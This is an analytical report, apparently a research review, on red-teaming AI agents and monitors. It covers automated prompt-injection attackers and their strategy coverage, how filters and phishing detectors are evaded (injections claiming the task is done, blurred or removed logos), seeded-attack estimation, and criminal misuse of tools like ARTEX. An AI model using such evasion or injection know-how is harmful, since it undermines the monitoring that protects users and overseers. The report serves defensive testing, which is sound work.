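When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and releases the updated agent. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and it feeds in techniques that it sees real attackers use. This loop would be well suited to testing detection, because OpenAI knows which injections it planted. However, the company published no attack success rate, detection rate or number of attacks. It says the attacker found strategies absent from its human red team's work and from outside reports. This is some evidence of wider coverage, but readers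 cannot judge the size of the gain without a count or list of those strategies.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-Red. OpenAI trained this attacker through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and used it to train GPT-5.6 (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, which could no longer reveal improvements. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company uses GPT-Red only in-house.

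### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Google and OpenAI both train their agents on the attacks they find. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on more attacks produces a stronger agent, using two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool attacked the small language model Qwen3-4B on 560 simulated tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked.

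PISmith broke 385 tasks (68.75%) and produced 7,132 working attacks, about 19 per broken task. RL-Hammer broke 187 tasks (33.39%) and produced 4,282 working attacks, about 23 per broken task. PISmith produced more attacks in total only because it broke more tasks.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 new cases with three attacks not used in training. One attack used prewritten text, and the other two, TAP and a genetic search, rewrote their injections up to about 250 times per case. The most successful attack on the copy trained on PISmith's attacks hijacked the agent in 19 cases, compared with 11 for the most successful attack on the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

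He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy correct actions instead of learning from rewards.

| Model and training method | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Attacks from PISmith | Cases hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Cases hijacked after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
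| Qwen, supervised | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama, supervised | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups, but this is weak evidence that size matters. The two Llama setups hardly test the effect of size, because PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's. The two Qwen setups do test it, but they gave opposite results. Three of the four differences are only one or two cases. The fourth, 19 against 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally vulnerable and each had faced its own random set of 40 cases.

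The cases were also unusually hard for Qwen, because He and colleagues chose ones where simple attacks had already worked on the undefended model. The result of 19 out of 40 therefore does not mean that attacks would hijack the agent 47.5% of the time in general.

Another explanation for the gap is that the RL-Hammer copy had become worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, the original Qwen completed 60 of 97 tasks. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks completed 59 and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's completed 53. An agent that gives up early is hard to hijack, which may account for some of the RL-Hammer copy's resistance. The experiment is good evidence that a large collection of attacks does not guarantee a strong defence, but weak evidence that a larger one makes the defence worse.

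### The same strategy in new words

He et al. suspect that both tools reuse the same attacks. For example, an attacking model may find that it can mislead the agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished. It earns the full reward each time it reuses this claim, so it can collect thousands of successes across hundreds of tasks without finding another weakness.

Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these work on the wording of the attacks. PISmith's bonus for randomness shrinks once enough attacks succeed, which reduces the pressure to explore. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding injections whose text differed. The tool earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

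To look past the wording of successful injections, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each one redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into lists of numbers and looked for 32 basic strategies whose combinations could reproduce the descriptions as closely as possible. They call the result a strategy dictionary. When a new injection arrives, another language model grades how fully the dictionary's strategies explain it, and the researchers convert the grade to a scale from 0 to 1.

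The researchers built a series of dictionaries from each tool's growing collection of attacks and used them to explain a set of attacks that the tools had never produced. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its later dictionaries should explain more of this set. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's scores stopped improving or drifted down after the first two dictionaries, although its collection continued to grow.

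This supports the diagnosis, but the measure has problems. Adding attacks to a collection cannot remove a strategy from it, so if the score falls as the collection grows, the scoring method must be partly responsible. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies outweigh rare ones in the calculation. They did not check the language model's grades against human judgements. They do not claim that poor coverage is the only reason for the weaker defence.

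### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, adds a reward for novelty:

novelty reward = *s* × (1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed, and *E* is the grade for how well the dictionary explains it. A working injection with a familiar strategy might have an *E* of 0.9 and earn 0.1, while one with an unfamiliar strategy might have an *E* of 0.2 and earn 0.8. Failed injections earn nothing, so the attacking model cannot profit from strange text that does not work. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the older strategies in it. A new strategy therefore soon stops paying, and the attacking model cannot return to an old one for an easy reward.

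PIPETTE broke 70.54% of the 560 tasks on Qwen and collected 8,299 working attacks, more than either of the other tools. When the researchers trained agents on its collections with the same methods as before, hijacked cases fell to 8 and 1 out of 40 for Qwen and to 4 and 2 for Llama. The largest collection gave the strongest defence in all four setups, although size alone predicted little.

The novelty reward may not fully explain PIPETTE's advantage over the other tools. PIPETTE attacked 12 tasks at each training step and the others attacked four, so over 250 steps it attacked each task about five times on average, while they attacked each task fewer than two times. He and colleagues acknowledge that the tools sampled tasks differently. They tested parts of their defensive training by removing them one at a time, but they did not test the novelty reward this way.

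Other research gives mixed support for such rewards. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used a simpler one, which favoured attacks whose text was less similar to reference attacks. The reward slightly lowered the success rate on familiar goals and raised it on new ones, so even a text-based measure can help. But with some settings, including those that had worked best without the reward, training collapsed and almost no attacks succeeded.

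The complete PIPETTE system also changes how the agent learns to defend itself. Before each action, the agent checks whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. Training also rewards or penalises individual words in the agent's output, instead of scoring the task as a whole. This is meant to keep the agent from abandoning a task whenever a document looks suspicious.

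The genetic search was the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, and the table shows how many of the 40 hard cases it broke.

| Model | Without added defence | With an earlier training method | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 28 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 37 | – | 4 |

The average success rate of five kinds of fixed attack, with 420 cases each, fell from 33.3% to 0.5% on the small Qwen model and from 13.5% to 0.4% on Llama.

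Training had little effect on the agents' ordinary performance. With no attack present, the small Qwen model completed 63 of 97 tasks, compared with 60 before training, and Llama completed 40, compared with 39. The two larger models each completed one task fewer than before. Performance under attack fell slightly for the larger Qwen model, which finished the user's task in 36 of the 40 hard cases during the genetic search, down from 39. A more persistent attacker might do better than these searches did, because each stopped after about 250 attempts and used a small attacking model.

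### Counting strategies when testing a monitor

He and colleagues trained agents to ignore injections, but they did not train or test a monitor on the three collections. Their main result therefore does not show that a repetitive collection would produce a poor detector or a misleading detection rate. Rewordings may be more useful for a monitor than for an agent, because a filter that reads text can depend on particular words, and a thousand versions of the same trick would help reveal that dependence.

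The same paper gives more direct evidence that a detector's results depend on the kind of attack. The researchers protected the small Qwen model with PromptGuard, a filter that removes text it classifies as an injection. One kind of fixed attack then failed in all 420 cases, while another still worked in 31% of them. A team that used only the first kind could run thousands of variations without discovering that the second kind gets past the filter.

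The mix of attacks in a test can distort a filter's overall detection rate. In the tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's perplexity filter caught 75% of Beam Search attacks and none from the other two methods. If a red team launched 900 Beam Search attacks and 50 from each of the other methods, the filter would catch 675 of the 1,000, or 67.5%. With equal numbers from each method, the same filter would catch 25%.

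Repetition also makes a perfect score look stronger than it is. If a monitor caught all of 7,132 independent attacks, its miss rate would be below about 0.04% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. But if those attacks were rewordings of ten strategies, and the monitor caught either every rewording of a strategy or none, the test would amount to ten trials. The monitor could then miss up to 26% of strategies, at the same confidence level. This bound also assumes that the ten strategies were a random sample of those real attackers use.

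The following advice is an inference, because none of these studies tested it on a working monitor. A team should report how many distinct strategies it used and the detection rate for each, as well as the total number of attacks. "We launched 7,000 attacks using 12 strategies, and the monitor caught more than 95% of the attacks for nine strategies and fewer than 10% for the other three" is far more useful than "we caught 90% of 7,000 attacks". Adding another thousand copies of the most easily detected attack would not improve a result reported this way.

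*AutoPI* (2026) calculates coverage as the share of categories in a list of techniques for which an attacker succeeded at least once. Because one lucky success is enough to cover a category, it also measures how much the successful attacks differ. The distance between two attacks is the number of techniques that only one of them uses, divided by the number that either uses. If one attack combines techniques A and B and another combines B and C, the distance is two out of three, or 0.67. An average distance near zero between pairs of attacks means that the attacker keeps using the same techniques. *AutoPI* compares attackers at the same number of successes, since a larger sample will usually contain more techniques by chance.

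*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) similarly recommends tracking how varied the attacks are during training, as well as how often they succeed. A red team could plot the number of distinct strategies found against the number of attacks launched. If the curve has been flat for the last 5,000 attacks, running the same tool for longer will probably add little, and a different tool or a human tester may be a better use of the budget.

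Both *AutoPI* and PIPETTE measure variety only among successful attacks. A team testing a monitor should also label failed attacks, because they count towards the detection rate. Reasonable people may disagree about whether two attacks use the same strategy, as they do about technique labels in ATT&CK. If the red team defines the strategies after seeing the results, it can report almost as many as it likes. It should fix the list of strategies before the test, publish the definitions with the results, and have a person check a sample of any labels that a language model assigned.

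## The attacks that a deployed phishing detector received

Contestants wrote the attacks in LLMail-Inject, and trained models wrote those in Google's and OpenAI's tests, but criminals may do something quite different. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined phishing pages that a security company's detector had failed to classify with confidence. A phishing page imitates a known brand's website, such as PayPal's, to steal passwords or other private data.

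The title refers to laboratory attacks that calculate the gradient, which is how much each small change to an input would affect the model's output. The attacker uses the gradient to choose what to change next. At a research seminar in July 2022, attendees from industry had objected that "real attackers guess". Hyrum Anderson, a co-author, had earlier described Microsoft's attack on its own Azure service.

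### How the researchers chose the pages

In July 2022 alone, the company's deep learning detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a small subset of the rest more closely and published screenshots of 100 pages.

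Three of the same researchers later worked on *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), which shows what such a sample can miss. The paper describes a commercial detector that compares each page with the genuine websites of known brands. The detector treats a page as phishing if it closely resembles a brand's site but is not genuine, and as harmless if the resemblance is weak. Only pages in between go to an analyst.

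If the first company's queue worked the same way, a page disguised well enough to get a low score would never have appeared in it. The 100 pages would then be attacks that only partly succeeded.

### What the attackers had done

Two researchers tried to infer how each page had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reproduce the counts:

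| Apparent method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several methods. Eykholt and colleagues summarise the methods as blurring, cropping and misspelling, although the list has no separate category for misspelling. They add that none of the pages used an existing attack algorithm.

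Simple methods also did well in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

The phishing study is good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that attackers never use algorithms. Many published attacks make changes too slight to see, so two people looking at pages could easily miss them. Even if the researchers could recognise every such attack and had picked the 100 pages at random, finding none would still allow a true share of up to 3%. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

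Some of the odd features may not have been tricks. A phisher might have blurred a logo to fool the detector or just copied a poor image, and Yuan and colleagues point out that nobody could be sure which without asking the attacker.

Some of these pages may also do little harm. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people, who recognised the evasive pages from real attackers as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing, and some pages fooled almost all of them. A team that counts missed attacks should therefore also record which ones would have deceived their targets.

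### Estimating how many real attacks went unnoticed

Defenders cannot count the real attacks they missed, but they can estimate the number with seeded attacks. The method comes from software testing. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, credits it to Harlan Mills, who described it in a 1972 report for IBM. One member of a test team plants known faults in a program, and the others look for faults. If they find 70 of 100 planted faults, they have probably found about 70% of the original faults.

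Suppose a team seeds *S* faults and finds *s* of them, along with *n* real ones. If it finds both kinds at the same rate, then *s*/*S* = *n*/*N*, where *N* is the total number of real faults. Rearranging gives

*N* = *nS*/*s*.

The same formula works for attacks. If a company seeds 40 attacks and its monitoring catches 30 of them, along with 6 real incidents, the estimated number of real incidents is 6 × 40/30 = 8, so the monitoring has probably missed two.

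Chance can have a large effect on numbers this small. If the monitoring catches 75% of attacks, it has about a 5% chance of finding six or fewer out of 12 real incidents, so six missed incidents would be unlikely but possible. The 75% is also uncertain, because a result of 30 out of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 59% to 87%. Across that range, the estimated total varies from about 7 to 10 incidents.

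The formula is useless when a team has found no real attacks, because it then gives an estimate of zero however many seeded attacks the monitoring missed. But if 28 real attacks have occurred and the monitoring catches only 10% of real attacks, it has about a 5% chance of missing all 28.

### When real attacks differ from seeded ones

The estimate depends on the monitoring catching real and seeded attacks at the same rate. In the example above, the company knows that its monitoring caught 75% of the seeded attacks, but not what share of the real ones it caught. The table shows how many incidents there would have been at different detection rates, given that the monitoring found six.

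| Share of real attacks caught | Real incidents | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 | 18 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 |

The formula gives 8 in every case. That estimate is too low if real attacks are harder to notice than seeded ones, and the company then feels safer than it is. If real attacks are easier to notice, the estimate is too high, and the company may spend money looking for attacks that never happened.

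A more recent study shows how large the error could be. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Phishpedia, a research detector that recognises brands by their logos. They paired screenshots of well-known websites with fake web addresses, then altered the logos in various ways.

| Change to the logo | Pages Phishpedia caught |
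|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Altered slightly by attack algorithms | 59% |
| Blurred | 32% |
| Colours changed | 18% |
| Removed | 11% |

The simple changes lowered the detection rate much more than the algorithms did. If a company with this detector seeded only algorithmic attacks and found 59% of them, along with six real phishing pages, it would estimate that there were about 10 real pages in total. But if the real phishers had all removed the logos, the true number would be closer to 52.

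A team can reduce this error by calculating the estimate separately for each kind of attack. For instance, the monitoring might have caught 19 of the 20 seeded pages with altered logos and 11 of the 20 without logos, which is still 75% overall. But if none of the six real pages it caught had a logo, the estimate is 6 × 20/11, or about 11 real pages, of which about five went unnoticed.

Attacks of the same kind can differ in how hard they are to detect. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 408 versions of 17 programs, each version with one planted error. Some of the planted errors were harder to find than others, and the same was true of the programs' own errors. Testers tend to find the easy errors first, so the real attacks a team knows about may be a poor guide to the ones it has missed.

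The measured detection rate also depends on where the seeded attacks enter the system. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that Facebook's spam detection has several layers. The first layers block attacks on a large scale, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. If a red team fed its attacks straight into that model, it would skip the defences that stop many real attackers and would measure the detection rate of only the last layer.

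Pfleeger suggests basing seeded faults on the records of similar past projects, but warns that projects that seem similar may be quite different. She also describes an alternative that needs no seeding. Two teams test the same program independently, and the overlap between their findings indicates how many faults both have missed. If the first team finds *x* faults, the second finds *y*, and *q* faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is *xy*/*q*. If the teams find 25 and 30 faults, with 15 in common, the estimate is 50.

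A company could apply this to real attacks by comparing its monitoring with customer complaints. If the monitoring found 12 attacks, customers reported 10, and 8 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 15. The two lists together contain 14 attacks, so one is probably missing from both.

This method assumes that the two sources are independent. If both mainly pick up crude attacks, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. For phishing, the estimate may instead be too high. Yuan and colleagues found that people were better at recognising the evasive pages than ordinary phishing pages, so customers may be especially likely to report what the detector misses, which would make the overlap too small.

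### Other records of real attacks

To make seeded attacks realistic, a team needs to know what real attackers do. Every available record leaves some attackers out.

Ji and colleagues have the largest phishing sample. They started with 15.7 million web addresses that security companies, banks and others had reported between July 2021 and July 2023. Their software could open 6.1 million of them. They grouped similar screenshots and kept groups with more than 20 members, which left 451,514 pages. The sample excludes pages that nobody reported and many that disappeared quickly. It probably also excludes pages designed for a single victim, because they would not belong to a large group.

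The researchers reviewed 6,000 pages that six research detectors had missed, 1,000 for each detector. For the four detectors that rely on logos, about 60% of the missed pages had visible differences, such as added text, a new background or no logo at all. The most common difference was an outdated logo, in about 11% of cases. A phisher can easily copy an old version of a website, so the outdated logo may not have been a trick.

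The other 40% had logos that looked like the real ones. Some had changes in places that affected the detector but that people would hardly notice, and Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may have made these changes deliberately. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers had retrained the detectors themselves, so the phishers could not have tuned their pages against those exact versions.

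Unfamiliar brands were a bigger problem than disguise for some detectors. With an updated list of logos, Phishpedia caught 88% of pages that imitated brands on its list, but only 70% when the test also included other brands. Similarly, most of the 9,000 uncertain pages in the earlier study were unlike the training data. A realistic exercise should therefore include undisguised pages that imitate brands missing from the detector's logo list or training data.

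Incident collections cover more kinds of AI. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by an evasion attack of the kind that researchers study. But the database can only include attacks that someone noticed, recognised and reported. MITRE ATLAS contains some real crimes. In one, two fraudsters in China used a deepfake app to turn photographs into moving faces, fed these to a face recognition system through a phone modified to bypass its camera, and then issued fake tax invoices. ATLAS also includes demonstrations by researchers, which make up three of the four cases that Eykholt and colleagues discuss, so a team that copied its case studies without checking who carried out the attacks would partly be imitating other red teams.

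AI companies can see attacks that never reach a public collection, such as the campaigns to copy Claude that Anthropic has reported. The lab that tested thousands of techniques before its main campaign was much more systematic than the phishers seem to have been, perhaps because copying a leading model is worth far more than a single phishing page. However, a provider's report covers only the attacks that the provider detected on its own service, and the provider decides what to publish.

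A company could also set up a decoy, such as a chatbot with no real customers and some fake confidential files. Almost anyone who tried to extract the files would be an attacker or a researcher, so the company would have few harmless requests to sort through. The decoy would record failed attempts too, which are often missing from collections of incidents. But it would mainly attract people who scan the internet for easy targets, and a careful attacker might recognise it and leave.

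### Dividing the effort between known and new attacks

Copying past attacks is not enough, because attackers can change their methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that defences against evasion attacks must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It describes new techniques that got around seven of nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference. The defences had mostly made gradients harder to use, which stopped the standard attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

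Eykholt and colleagues reply that this standard has made researchers reject useful defences for being imperfect, while they accept attacks with unrealistic assumptions. Their example is a published attack in which a doctor or nurse evades software that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker has to know the software's inner workings and a large part of the hospital's access log. In the version with partial knowledge, the attacker has to know about 24,700 requests a week, while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked every day would see about 140.

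Both sides have a point, and a red team can also simulate attackers who fall between those who only repeat past attacks and those who know everything about the system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the ones that work best, without calculating gradients. This attacker needs patience and a way to see the results, which is much easier to get than the hospital's log.

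None of these studies compares ways of dividing a testing budget between estimating how many real attacks went unnoticed and looking for new weaknesses. The estimate requires many seeded attacks, in roughly the proportions seen in recent incidents. The search for weaknesses requires varied attacks, but a few attempts with each method may be enough to reveal a gap.

A team that can run 100 attacks a quarter might therefore base 70 on recent incidents and use the other 30 to try ten new methods three times each. If the monitoring caught 63 of the 70 and 9 of the 30, the team should report 90% and 30% separately and use only the 90% to estimate missed incidents.

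To choose the new methods, the team could ask what access each one requires, how much effort it would take and how much harm it could do. The answers will change over time. The phishing pages date from 2022, and automated tools like those Google tested have since made it easy to develop an effective prompt injection. When a new method appears in a real incident, the team should move it into the larger group and use the free place to test another new method.

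A company with no record of real incidents cannot yet make a sound estimate. It could start with an even split and take the known attacks from organisations with similar systems. It should then report the detection rate for those attacks without converting it into a number of missed incidents.

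## Published attack tools in the hands of attackers

The phishers who blurred logos by hand needed little technology, but other attackers may download ready-made tools. Counterfit, Arsenal and IBM's MLOKit let security staff attack machine learning systems without being specialists in the field. All three are free, so criminals with no training in machine learning can use them too.

MITRE acknowledges this in ATLAS, which lists researchers' published code among the things that attackers obtain before an attack. It gives the libraries CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as examples. According to Microsoft, Counterfit runs attacks from the last of these. MITRE later connected Counterfit to its own emulation platform, so the same library appears in MITRE's work both as a resource for attackers and as a testing tool.

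Microsoft modelled Counterfit's terminology on Metasploit and PowerShell Empire, which professional testers already knew. Criminals know them too. The history of such tools is the best available guide to what could happen to newer ones such as Counterfit.

### Tools for attacking ordinary networks

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that imitates an intruder who has already broken into a network. Red teams use it to control compromised machines from a central server and spread to others. Its owner, Fortra, vets customers, but criminals share cracked copies of older versions. Europol has connected unlicensed copies to investigations into the Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti malware families. In 2023 Microsoft linked ransomware groups that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

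In the last week of June 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus, an international police action against these copies. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken down 593 of them (86%) by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years.

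The police action can explain only part of that fall, because the two years began well before it, at about the time when Microsoft, Fortra and an association of healthcare companies won a US court order against the infrastructure behind cracked copies. Fortra also counted copies of its own product rather than attacks, and criminals can switch to other tools. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (November 2026) listed three free remote-control tools that intruders had installed in recent attacks, including AdaptixC2, which does much the same job as Cobalt Strike.

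Fortra could go to court because the criminals were using its product without a licence. Developers of open-source tools usually do not have this option, because they have given everyone permission to copy their tools.

In 2020, Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, compiled a list of 129 open-source attack tools and looked for them in malware samples and published reports on hacking groups. The tools' users ranged from criminal gangs to groups working for governments. The most popular tools included code libraries for hiding a program inside another program's memory, and remote-control tools such as Empire, one of the two tools on which Microsoft modeled Counterfit.

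However, attackers rarely adopted tools that took real expertise to use, even powerful ones. They also made little use of open-source password stealers, apparently because underground sellers offered better ones. Litvak suggested that researchers should make the attack tools they publish harder to adapt, or build in unusual values that defenders can look for.

His findings support the worry about unskilled attackers, since ease of use seems to have affected which tools spread. But they don't reveal how many attacks would have happened anyway. The password stealers show that some attackers had other suppliers, and a gang that used a free library might otherwise have bought or written one.

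### From HexStrike to ARTEX

Newer tools use language models to automate much of an attacker's work. HexStrike AI, an open-source project from 2025, connects a language model to more than 150 security programs and uses the model to select which ones to run. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use the tool against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment. Some claimed to have broken into systems with it, and some offered vulnerable systems for sale.

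This was good evidence of interest but weak evidence of use, because forum sellers have reasons to exaggerate and anyone can compile a list of vulnerable systems with an ordinary scan. Official confirmation came more than a year later, in December, when CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) named HexStrike among five tools that the agency had observed attackers using. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. But CISA does not connect HexStrike with any particular incident, and it declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

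More is documented about ARTEX, another tool on CISA's list. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects one. The developer published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI, and criminals were using it by August. (A second article by Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August as the release date.) The developer said the tool was for authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and withdrew it on 8 October.

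By then it had done considerable damage. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The size of another campaign, which began with a breach of the software company ConnectWise, is less certain. According to the FBI's alert, it enabled access to more than 2,250 of the affected customers' systems, but a later copy of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. If the later wording is correct, the 2,250 figure counts attempts, and the number of successful break-ins is unknown.

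Most of these were attacks on ordinary networks, but some involved AI services. Greig describes an Amazon study of groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models and then used that access for further thefts. Another campaign used live deepfakes to pass the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. A company that monitors an AI system therefore has reason to watch for general attack tools as well as specialised ones.

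In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that attackers were combining software meant for red teams with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The officials had seen no new kinds of attack, but the speed, persistence and cost of attacks had changed. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything they saw.

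An example from the security company CrowdStrike shows how little skill an attacker may need. The attacker told an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without explaining how to search or what to look for. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a system handled database queries.

These tools try so many things that they generate plenty of suspicious traffic, and the NCSC considers them easy to detect for now. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that future versions may be stealthier. Even when defenders detect an attack, they may have little time to respond. The FBI says that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In CISA's exercise of November 2024, the defenders took hours to cut off a red team that was already sending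 data out. A response that slow to an ARTEX attack could come after the attacker had finished.

Attackers may also pretend to be testers. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that the labels identifying software in network traffic may contain reassuring words such as "authorized". ("Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that a presidential order requires the term.) A security team that expects an exercise might ignore such traffic. It can avoid this by checking the traffic against the organisers' records of seeded attacks.

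ARTEX stayed in circulation after it was withdrawn. People had already copied and adapted the code, and a commercial version exists. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that the security company Censys found 1,465 machines running exposed copies in early November, a month after the withdrawal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which relays reporting by The Hacker News, gives a cumulative count of 8,427 exposed control panels from June to late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal.

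These figures include researchers and red teams, so they are not counts of criminals. The withdrawal may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how quickly the tool would have spread otherwise, and publicity about the attacks probably attracted new users at the same time. The figures do show that a developer who withdraws a tool after three months can't undo its release.

### The missing record for machine learning tools

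Together, CISA and the NCSC name eight AI-driven attack tools. Neither list includes Counterfit, MLOKit, PyRIT or garak, and the publications that introduced Counterfit and MLOKit do not describe criminals using either tool. The documented misuse involves tools for breaking into networks rather than tools for attacking models.

This absence is some evidence of low demand, since criminals were using ARTEX within about a month of its release and Counterfit has been public since 2021. Low demand would also fit with the phishing pages in the previous section, whose makers apparently needed no attack algorithm. Stealing a model through a training platform also requires credentials, and someone who has them can use the platform's normal download function instead of MLOKit.

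But misuse of tools like Counterfit and garak would be much harder to notice. ARTEX attacks ordinary networks, which many organisations monitor, and its exposed control panels show up in internet scans. An attacker runs Counterfit or garak on their own computer and sends queries to the target. The tool leaves no file with the victim, so Litvak's search through malicious software would not have found it. The victim might not have recorded the queries, and even a complete record might show only that the attacker used a particular algorithm, which they could have taken directly from a research library rather than from the tool.

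A tool could be used in many attacks without any of them being publicly reported. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of being recognised and publicly reported by its victim, 300 attacks would still have about a 5% chance of producing no reports. No one has measured the real rate, so the lack of reported cases does not put an upper limit on the number of attacks.

A team could learn more by attacking its own system with one of the tools, such as Counterfit, and checking whether the monitoring recognises the tool's queries. A year without alerts is evidence that criminals have not used the tool only if the monitoring can recognise those queries.

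### When publication helps the defence

Defenders of publication point out that the attack algorithms were already public. Most of Counterfit's attacks came from existing libraries, which a capable attacker could have used directly. Security staff, by contrast, often lack the time or training to turn a research paper into a test. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, make a related argument about AI models that answer security questions. The same scan can help a company find weaknesses to fix or help a criminal break in, but they say that most people who ask for such help are developers, students and defenders. They give no figures for this, and they work for Scale AI, which sells testing services.

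The case against publication is that most attackers are not highly capable, and a convenient tool may let unskilled attackers carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't, while adding little to what skilled ones can do. Litvak's finding that complex tools went largely unused supports this argument, as does the FBI's conclusion that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complicated attacks on many targets at once. How much damage attackers can do matters more than how many there are, so a tool whose users are mostly honest can still do more harm than good if each attack is serious enough.

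Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offered a way to weigh these arguments in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which asks how much publication helps attackers and defenders. For attackers, this depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether enough people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

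Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed too much from the debate about software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can write a patch and send it to every customer. Publishing AI research may not help defenders in the same way, because a fix may be partial, expensive or impossible.

The effect of publishing an attack tool together with a fix depends heavily on how many companies apply the fix. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 attackers a month each make one attempt, and 40% succeed. Someone then publishes a tool that triples the number of attackers, along with a fix that lowers the success rate to 10% at companies that apply it. The attackers choose their targets at random.

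| Situation | Attempts a month | Average success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Published, nobody has applied the fix | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| Half of targets have applied it | 300 | 25% | 75 |
| 90% have applied it | 300 | 13% | 39 |
| All have applied it | 300 | 10% | 30 |

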